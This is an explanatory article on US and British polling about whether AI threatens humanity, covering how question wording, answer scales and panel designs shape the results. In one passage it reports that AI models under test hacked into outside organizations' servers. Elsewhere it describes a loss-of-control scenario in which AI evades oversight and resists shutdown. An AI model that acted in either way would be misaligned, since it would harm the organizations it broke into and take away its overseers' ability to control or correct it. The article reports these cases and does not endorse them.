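# Public attitudes toward AI as a threat to humanity: how stable they are and why brief persuasion moves them little

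## The belief, the claim about it, and the terms needed

The *threat belief* is the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Many people tell pollsters that they hold some version of it. Researchers have begun to test what changes this belief, and some results suggest that a short article, talk or chat changes it less than it changes opinions about particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, hiring or self-driving cars. That would be a little odd, because few people have thought about human extinction for long, and one might expect barely examined views to change easily. Other experiments have changed the belief, though, and the claim that it resists persuasion can mean at least three different things.

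The belief rests on two dangers, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if they become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, explained the reasoning to a Canadian parliamentary committee. Developers train today's systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody really understands how they work. Companies can give a system goals only approximately, and if the system is far smarter than people, even a small error in its goals might lead it to take the resources people need to survive. The system would not need to be malicious. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's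 thought experiment, described in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an advanced AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance when a state or terrorist group uses an AI system to help design a pathogen and then releases the pathogen in many places at once.

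Many frightening things fall outside the definition. In Dnes.bg's *Възходът на изкуствения интелект* (2023), a Bulgarian news article on doomsday scenarios, the AI expert Joanna Bryson can imagine someone using AI to spread a poison such as anthrax faster, but she considers that a terrible weapon, not an existential threat. A person can fear such a weapon, or a swarm of AI programs that cripples the internet, without thinking that humanity could end.

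Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. More than 100 of them gave guidance on the International AI Safety Report of February 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, the report found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, though not enough to make a loss of control possible, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi". Because of this uncertainty, a researcher who shifts someone's belief about the threat usually doesn't know whether the new belief is more accurate, as they would when correcting a false belief about vaccines.

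### How the idea reached the public

The idea that AI could threaten humanity predates the technology. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected machines to end up in control of people. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop machines that pursued their own objectives. Film brought the idea to a much larger audience. According to Dnes.bg, the red-eyed cyborg played by Arnold Schwarzenegger in *The Terminator* proved a seductive image, especially for the media. Experts have spent years rejecting it. In September 2026, journalists at the Hindustan Times were still explaining in *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* that the argument was about misuse and loss of control, not anything in the *Terminator* films.

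On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signers call on the world to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, on a par with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated it. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organizers first showed it to a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and that it then reached the big AI laboratories, where some employees also signed. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately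 short so that people who shared the general worry could sign even if they disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. A long menu of proposals, he said, "dilutes the message".

The organizers wrote in the preamble that the most severe risks from AI are hard to raise and that the statement should make it common knowledge how many experts take them seriously. In an announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming strange. Most Americans already saw AI as a threat before the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of them said that AI threatens humanity's future.

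In 2026 the warnings grew more urgent, and many came from the companies that build AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out the risks in January. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three other organizations during tests. Earlier arguments had often concerned hypothetical future systems, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* credits the shift to real incidents in part for what came next. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. His warning was viewed more than 70 million times, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace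 the Frontier*, then called for slower progress, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on Saturday, September 12, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Eleven days later Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman urged world leaders to cooperate before AI outran human control, according to Compton and Lachter (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*.

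Not everyone accepted the warnings. President Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and some critics suspect that the companies describe catastrophes partly to make their work look important. Still, people given a one-page warning in late 2026 have probably heard the argument before.

### Belief, attitude, effect, frame

Opinion researchers distinguish some terms that everyday speech treats as the same. A *belief* is a judgment about what is or could be true, such as that AI could cause human extinction. An *attitude* is an evaluation for or against something, such as a voter's support for slowing AI companies down. A *specific-use attitude* is an opinion about one use of AI, such as a patient's preference that an AI system not read her scan.

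Agreeing with the 2023 statement means taking a position on priorities, even though the statement looks like an expression of the threat belief. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can agree wholeheartedly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people about both the statement and the probability before a talk at Harvard. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 93% agreed with the statement, but only 57% put the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 40% or higher. (AI researchers often call such a stated probability a person's *p(doom)*.) So at least a third of these people agreed with the statement while putting the probability below 40%. Polls that have put the statement's exact wording to the public therefore measure an attitude, and their results will tend to run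 higher than those of polls that ask how likely the disaster is.

A *persuasion effect* is the difference in answers between people who received a message and comparable people who did not. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns half of 2,000 people to read an article about AI catastrophe and the other half, the *control group*, to read one about gardening. If 48% of the first group and 43% of the control group then hold the threat belief, the persuasion effect is 5 percentage points. Reading the article is a *brief intervention*, a single exposure that lasts from minutes to about an hour.

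*Framing* means stressing some considerations about a subject over others. An article about AI in hospitals that focuses on misread scans frames the subject differently from one that focuses on tumors caught early, even if both are accurate. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a similar contrast in a study by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others read about present harms such as discrimination, and others read about benefits. In practice, framing is hard to separate from information, because a headline about catastrophe may also give readers new information.

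### Three things "resists persuasion" can mean

The claim that the threat belief resists persuasion may mean that the national percentage stays the same, for example at 45% in polls a year apart. Repeated polls can show whether it does. The claim may also mean that individuals keep the same answer, so that whoever said yes last spring says yes again this spring. To test this, researchers need a *panel*, a survey that returns to the same people at several dates. Or the claim may mean that messages have small or short-lived effects, and researchers need an experiment with a control group to measure those.

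Each claim can be true while the other two are false. The invented figures below describe three towns of 1,000 adults each. Pollsters asked about the threat belief twice, and experimenters then tested the same short article in each town.

| Town | Yes, first poll | Yes, second poll | Residents who changed their answer | Article's effect after a day | Article's effect after a month | The one claim that holds |
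|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 500 | 500 | 400 of 1,000 | +15 points | +12 points | The percentage does not move |
| Brook | 400 | 500 | 0 of the 800 who stayed | +15 points | +12 points | Individuals do not change |
| Carrow | 400 | 550 | 250 of 1,000 | +1 point | 0 points | Messages have small or short-lived effects |

In Ashby, 200 people went from yes to no and another 200 from no to yes, so the total stayed the same although 400 people had changed their answers. Perhaps many of them had no settled view and answered on impulse. In Brook, ten years passed between the polls. Nobody who stayed changed their answer, but 200 older residents, of whom 40 had said yes, died or moved away, and 200 younger ones, of whom 140 said yes, replaced them. In Carrow, a run of alarming news moved 200 people to yes while 50 went the other way, and the article that followed had almost no further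 effect.

The Brook example is strained because a percentage cannot move in an unchanged population unless somebody changes their answer, so the example needed a decade of deaths and arrivals. Over a few months, steady individuals more or less guarantee a steady percentage. But we cannot infer steady individuals from a steady percentage, because two polls can have the same result even if different people gave each answer.

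Real data can also be mixed. At the Harvard talk, the average probability people gave rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, yet 61% chose the same answer before and after. Someone could cite the average as evidence that opinions moved, or the 61% as evidence that they were stable. Neither number deserves much weight alone, because Kestin and Soares had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker. The answer options were also ranges up to 20 points wide, so a person who moved from 45% to 55% would count as unchanged.

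None of the three claims so far covers attitudes toward specific uses of AI, such as hiring software or self-driving cars. To claim that the threat belief resists persuasion more than those attitudes do, a researcher has to test both the same way, with messages of similar strength.

### Who acts on the answer

Campaigners and companies already act on guesses about what moves people. Hendrycks left specific scenarios out of the 2023 statement. Coxon thinks he needs to get better at explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, though he finds specific scenarios "very difficult to convey". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) sees tone as the problem. His impression is that some of the least sensible voices dominated the worries of 2023 and 2024, in language that put people off because it sounded like religion or science fiction, and he thinks a backlash was bound to follow. Other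 critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, but Hoes and Gilardi tested this worry and found no support for it. The other guesses may be right, but Hendrycks and Coxon can hardly both be right about detail for the same audience.

The three claims also matter to different people. A campaign group deciding whether to pay for leaflets needs to know how much persuasion changes attitudes and how long the change lasts. The group can't infer this from a steady national percentage, because Ashby's percentage was steady even though the article persuaded people there. A government considering a law to slow AI development cares more about the percentage, because it wants to know whether voters will still support the law in two years. Companies that hope to reassure the public have reason to look at whether individuals' views change. If the same people worry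 every year, the companies face a fixed group of opponents, but if people move in and out of worry, as in Ashby, most of the public will need reassuring at some point.

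## Asking people whether AI threatens humanity

Between mid-September and late October 2026, three national polls asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity. In one, 63% thought AI could destroy humanity. In another, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival, and in the third, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The questions differed, and so did the way journalists added up the answers, so the 40-point gap probably doesn't reflect a change in public opinion over those five weeks.

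### Rating a risk and stating a concern

Politico reported that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The figure comes from an online survey of 2,064 US adults by Public First, a London research firm, between September 13 and 15. Respondents rated the risk that AI destroys humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% chose almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, which together make up the 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

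Politico's 63% is the sum of the top three answers. Politico could have left out the people who said "moderate" and reported 37%, which would also have been accurate. But if the figure is meant to count everyone who thinks AI could threaten humanity, even 63% may be too low, because the remaining 22% includes both people who think the risk is very small and people who see no risk at all.

The top answer is also ambiguous. Blaze Media reported that 17% believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reported that 17% are almost certain it could. People who fit Blaze Media's description expect AI to destroy humanity, but someone who fits Landymore's might put the chance at one in a hundred and be very sure that it isn't zero.

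The 33% who called extinction a "high risk" of AI comes from a poll that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that many more respondents gave that rating to hacking of secure computer systems (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and growing inequality (54%). The University of Zurich reports a similar ordering from Hoes and Gilardi's study, in which most people worried more about immediate harms than about a future in which AI threatens humanity. The ABC result for extinction is close to Politico's 37% for a significant risk or worse, so people who answered "moderate" probably account for most of the 30-point gap between the headlines.

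Asking people how concerned they are is different from asking them about risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The wording is very mild, because a system that could potentially threaten survival may never do so, and people can survive a threat.

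The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, as the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out about an early YouGov poll. In that poll, 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Some may have meant that this was likely, and others that it would be terrible if it happened or that they felt anxious about it. A person who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and doesn't feel anxious about it can still reasonably answer "very concerned", because everyone would die.

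The answer options also matter. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports on a survey of 1,004 registered voters conducted between February 28 and March 2, 2026. When asked about AI eventually taking control of humans, 52% were extremely or very concerned and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. The scale had no "somewhat" option, so mildly worried people had to choose one side or the other, and many of them presumably chose an unconcerned answer. On Quinnipiac's scale, such people could answer "somewhat" and be counted in the 73%.

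Even which party worries more depends on the poll. Republicans in the Fox News sample were more concerned than voters as a whole (58% against 52%), but in the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Republicans may dislike the thought of machines in control more than they believe in extinction. The difference may instead come from the seven months between the polls, since President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" by the time of the second. Because both the wording and the date differed, these two polls can't show which explanation is right.

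### Could, will and should

Asking what AI *will* do ought to produce lower figures than asking what it *could* do, and it often does, but not reliably. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% of Americans called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The later figure is about half the earlier one, although warnings about AI had grown louder in between. The wording is a better explanation than a collapse in worry, because "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to choose and a disaster could destroy humanity as we know it but leave survivors.

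Putting a deadline in the question has a clearer effect. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years, and separately within 50. It weighted the answers to match the population and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The same people answered both questions, so the 13-point difference comes from the time horizon. YouGov's question that spring had no deadline, and 17% answered "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely". Some of those respondents may have been thinking centuries ahead.

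Questions about what *should* be a priority tend to produce large majorities. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulating AI, put the Center for AI Safety's statement to American voters almost word for word, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But questions about what *could* happen sometimes get more agreement. In the same polling, 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. A catastrophic event is a much lower bar than extinction, and some voters may have been reluctant to rank AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the statement does.

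KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. People can call all of these important without giving anything up. Reuters and Ipsos made respondents choose in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. So most people still favored caution when they had to choose, at least when the question didn't mention losing jobs or money.

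Forcing respondents to choose can also inflate a figure. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports a CNN poll from September in which nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. That group would include anyone who feels slightly uneasy and not at all excited, as well as anyone who expects AI to kill them.

### Giving a probability

Asking for a number seems to solve these problems, since 5% means the same to everyone. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four American polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. Respondents estimated how likely it was, "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology", that this would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The median answer was 11%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the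 average to 24%.

Respondents typed a number into a text box, moved a slider or pressed one of several buttons showing ranges. Those who saw buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that buttons for less than 1% and for 1–5% made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. This seems right. Someone facing an empty box has to come up with a scale as well as an answer, and may not think of 1% as an acceptable answer. Seeing two buttons at 5% or below suggests to respondents that sensible people often give answers that low.

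When AI Impacts asked for the probability again later in the survey, people who used sliders changed their answers more, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice without remembering the number. Some of what looks like a change of mind on a slider is only imprecision in setting it.

Because each button covers a range, the researcher also has to turn that range back into a single number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. For the button from 5% to 25%, that gives √(5 × 25), or about 11%, while the ordinary midpoint is 15%. Neither method is wrong, but the choice between them changes the recorded answer of everyone who pressed that button by about four points.

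AI Impacts calls these polls small and scrappy, and the exact levels are not very reliable. The direction of the button effect is more believable because the mechanism is ordinary. A commenter on the post had a more basic doubt, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Rethink Priorities found a similar median in an earlier American survey, about 15% for extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was only about 1%.

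Pollsters can also attach percentages to verbal answers. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the questionnaire of a 2018 survey in which 573 Americans rated the chance that AI would cause widespread harm around the world within 10 years, on bands such as "Unlikely: 5-20% chance". About 44% chose a band below 40%, 19% chose the middle band, 28% chose a band above 60% and 9% didn't know. The researchers then asked separately how bad the harm would be, and 15% chose "catastrophic". Asking how "concerned" people are combines these two judgments. The harm in the question was far less severe than extinction, though, so the figures can't serve as an early measure of the belief that AI threatens humanity.

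Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 11% could, without contradicting herself, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, and Jain's pollsters that extinction is not likely. Public First and Quinnipiac would count her in their headline majorities, while Jain would count her among the unworried.

### Naming threats without a prompt

All the questions so far mention AI. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain, without mentioning it, to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI or robots, while 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% asteroids and other cosmic events.

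In 2023, YouGov gave the British public a list and let people pick up to three items. About 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who wrote it in on Rethink Priorities' survey, which gave people three blanks to fill. The share for climate change was lower with the list, at 38%. Rethink Priorities explains the lower figure by how many answers people gave. Almost everyone filled all three of its blanks, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two items on average, which should lower every figure. AI still came out higher with the list. Either the idea doesn't occur to people until they see it, or they think of it but worry that writing "robots" would look silly.

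One way to test whether embarrassment keeps people from giving their real view is to ask them what others think. Rethink Priorities did this in its 2023 American survey. Respondents guessed on average that 18% of the population thought extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely, while the estimate from direct answers was 9%. Some people may have hidden their own view and revealed it in their guess about others, or respondents may just be bad at guessing. Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

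Rethink Priorities reports that when the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked open questions, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. The British and Dutch answers all came before the warnings of 2026. Answers to open questions depend on what comes to mind, so a run of alarming news would probably change them more than answers to other kinds of question.

The table ranks the main results from highest to lowest.

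| What people had to judge | Pollster and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, published October 2026 (KSAT) | US adults | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
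| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First for Politico, September 2026 (Blaze Media) | 2,064 US adults | 63% moderate or higher, 37% significant or higher |
| Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 (Android Central) | US adults | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | Fox News, February–March 2026 | 1,004 registered US voters | 52% extremely or very concerned |
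| Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | US adults | 33% high risk |
| Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | 27% likely |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI by a deadline | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 22% at least moderately likely in 50 years, 9% in 10 years |
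| Three likeliest causes of extinction, without a list | Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | 9% name AI |

### Polls that find little fear

In March 2026, six months before Landymore's headline about a terrified majority, another news site ran nearly the opposite headline, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026). The article described *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. They recruited 402 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

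Guingrich and Graziano collected their answers in June 2023, so the study was nearly three years old when the headline appeared. Its age doesn't explain much of the gap, because 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future in a poll taken only weeks before the study and cited by the Center for AI Safety. The wording explains more, because agreeing with the statement about AI taking over the world requires a person to be worried that it *will* happen. Someone who thinks a takeover is possible but rarely thinks about it would honestly disagree.

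The sample could have pushed the result either way. Participants were 18 to 65, mostly between 25 and 44, and Rethink Priorities found that year that younger people thought extinction from AI more likely, so their age should have raised the level of fear. But people who answer online surveys for money are probably at ease with technology, and in Guingrich and Graziano's data, people at ease with technology viewed AI more favorably. About half the participants had also just spent at least 10 minutes with a chatbot, so their answers may differ from those of the general public.

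Other surveys also suggest that people can hold the belief without worrying much. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a leading issue. It is unclear why people who expect extinction would care more about other issues. Some may feel that they can do nothing about it, and some may not have meant their answer very seriously.

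### AI acting alone, or people using it

The belief that AI threatens humanity covers both loss of control and misuse, and most of the questions above leave respondents to decide which one they are rating. When Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 33% understates how many Americans fear AI acting alone, because people who feared both dangers had to pick one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about each danger separately between September 16 and 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

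Some questions blur the misuse of AI with the loss of control over it. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults for the campaign group. It asked whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous" and gave as examples "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". A terrorist might use AI to develop a weapon, but an AI system that blackmails its own user is arguably out of control. A person could also say yes with only blackmail in mind, which threatens nobody's survival. The wording strongly encourages a yes, yet only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Many people may have no view until a pollster requires one, as the 20% who were unsure illustrate.

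### What a careful pollster would choose

A pollster who wants to measure the threat belief first has to decide what counts as holding it. If "could" means any chance above zero, nearly everybody may qualify, and the figure will say little. It is better to collect a probability and let readers draw their own line. Four questions, in this order, would do most of the work:

1. What three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? (People write their own answers.)
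2. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? (People type a number or choose "don't know".)
3. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that humanity will permanently lose control over its future to AI by 2100?
4. In the past month, how often have you worried about either of these?

The open question has to come first, because respondents who have already read about AI in the survey can't name it unprompted. Rethink Priorities left the question out of its large regular survey because of the time and cost. In Britain, it had a language model sort the answers into categories, which people then checked by hand. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) recorded spoken answers about AI from 1,087 US adults that spring. Spoken answers give a better sense of how firmly people hold a view, but someone still has to sort them into categories.

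Having people type a percentage into a text box avoids the hint that low-numbered buttons give, but people who rarely think in percentages may type something close to random. Offering a "don't know" option leaves fewer answers to analyze and makes for a less striking headline. Without it, people who have no view choose among the other answers and are likely to answer differently next time. Asking about extinction and loss of control separately takes longer, and distinguishing misuse from AI acting alone would need another pair of questions.

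Pollsters must also decide how much to explain. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Rethink Priorities found 48% a few months later, but it offered more answer options, so Monmouth's description may account for only part of the gap. Without any explanation, though, some respondents will be rating chatbots and others the *Terminator*. In a study of 16 worries about AI, researchers at Clearer Thinking randomly gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each worry and 203 people a full description.

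Randomly assigning people to different wordings is the only clean way to learn what a wording does. In the 2018 GovAI survey, each respondent saw a randomly chosen statement that AI, robots, or AI and robots together required careful management. Agreement was 84% for AI and about 82% for each of the other two, so swapping "AI" for "robots" made practically no difference. However, small effects are hard to detect this way. If a pollster gives each of two wordings to half of 2,000 people, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about 4 points, which would hide a smaller effect. A pollster who replaces an old question with a better one also loses the comparison with earlier years, unless half the sample still gets the old wording for at least one round.

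## Checking whether answers change on their own

Some people may change their answers between two surveys even if nobody tries to persuade them, so measuring the effect of an article or talk requires a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people say whether AI threatens humanity, read an article about it and answer again, and 200 of them change their answer. If 200 of another 1,000 people change theirs without reading anything, the changes in the first group don't show that the article had an effect. After the Harvard talk, 39% of the audience chose a different probability of disaster, but Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they couldn't know how many would have done so without the talk.

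People's answers can change without any persuasive message for two reasons. First, the news may change public opinion. If a study surveys people in August, has them read an article, and surveys them again in October, any effect of the news will look like an effect of the article. Second, people may answer inconsistently because they have no settled view or because the question is vague. Polls that repeat a question can detect the effect of the news, but researchers have to question the same people again to find inconsistent answers.

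### Polls that repeat a question about the threat

Long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data. In the United States, the extinction question that pollsters have repeated most often is YouGov's, which asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. On April 3, 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 36% for a YouGov survey at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

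The share of Americans who were concerned was nearly the same in April 2023 and June 2025, but it fell and rose again in between. If the figures are right, at least 10 in every 100 Americans stopped being concerned by the end of 2024, and at least 7 in 100 became concerned (or became concerned again) by the following June. That is at least 17 changes of answer per 100 people, and probably many more, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The later samples had only about 1,100 people each, so each figure could be off by about 4 points and the real swing may have been smaller.

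A figure belongs in the series only if its question was worded the same way as the others. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race. This figure isn't comparable to answers about AI, because some of those people were presumably thinking of nuclear weapons.

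Monmouth University (2023) reports only two telephone polls, in April 2015 and January 2023, that asked how worried people were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. The second poll took place two months after the release of ChatGPT and four months before the Center for AI Safety's well-known warning, so that warning can't explain the rise. Greater awareness doesn't obviously explain it either. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 35% between the two polls, but in 2023 these people were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

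Reuters and Ipsos have asked more broadly whether AI puts humanity's future at risk. Business Insider's *Trump supporters and Christians are the most worried* (2023) reports that 61% of adults thought so in May 2023. Government Technology's *What Percentage of Americans Think AI Is Bad for Humanity* gives 58% for August 2025, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* gives 62% for October 2026. The 58% refers to all adults and the 62% to registered voters, and CNA reports that about the same share of voters held this view in August 2025, so the 4-point difference is not good evidence that concern rose. Journalists also paraphrased the question differently in 2023, which makes that year's figure the least useful for comparison.

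In Britain the rise came later and faster. YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who picked AI or robots was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023 (YouGov, 2023), and no other cause had gained. Yet around one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no more than a year earlier. So AI may have moved up people's list of possible disasters without making them think a disaster was more likely.

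### Harm and jobs over the same years

If the belief that AI threatens humanity were unusually stable, it should have changed less than other opinions about AI. It sometimes did, but in the Monmouth polls it moved by 11 points while views on harm to society and on jobs barely changed. The table compares the main series.

| Opinion | Pollster | Results |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat** | | |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% Apr 2023, 43% Nov 2023, 36% Nov–Dec 2024, 37% Mar 2025, 43% June 2025 |
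| Worried that AI could threaten human existence | Monmouth University | 44% Apr 2015, 55% Jan 2023 |
| AI could put humankind's future at risk | Reuters/Ipsos (CNA) | 61% of adults May 2023, 58% of adults Aug 2025, 62% of voters Oct 2026 |
| **Harm and unease** | | |
| AI would do more harm than good to society | Monmouth University | 42% Apr 2015, 41% Jan 2023 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% Apr 2025, 55% Mar 2026, 53% Sept 2026 |
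| Effects of AI on society will be negative | YouGov | 34% Dec 2024, 40% Mar 2025, 41% Apr 2025, 47% June 2025 |
| **Jobs** | | |
| Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | Monmouth University | 72% Apr 2015, 73% Jan 2023 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% Apr 2025, 70% Mar 2026 |
| AI will reduce jobs in my industry (workers only) | YouGov | 48% Aug 2024, 31% June 2025 |

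Opinions about AI's effect on jobs have changed at least as much as the belief that AI threatens humanity, and not all in the same direction. Workers became much less likely to expect losses in their own industry between August 2024 and June 2025. But Quinnipiac University (2026) found a 14-point rise over the following year in the share of people expecting fewer jobs in general. Most of that rise probably came early, because YouGov (2026) found no significant change on a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours stayed at 34% or 35% in four YouGov polls from July 2023 to June 2025. People seem to hold a fairly steady view of their own job prospects, while the news changes their view of other people's.

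Three measures of general unease about AI moved differently between 2023 and 2025. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share saying AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, a dip and recovery much like that of YouGov's extinction question. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, worry about AI's impact on people's lives and on society was higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023.

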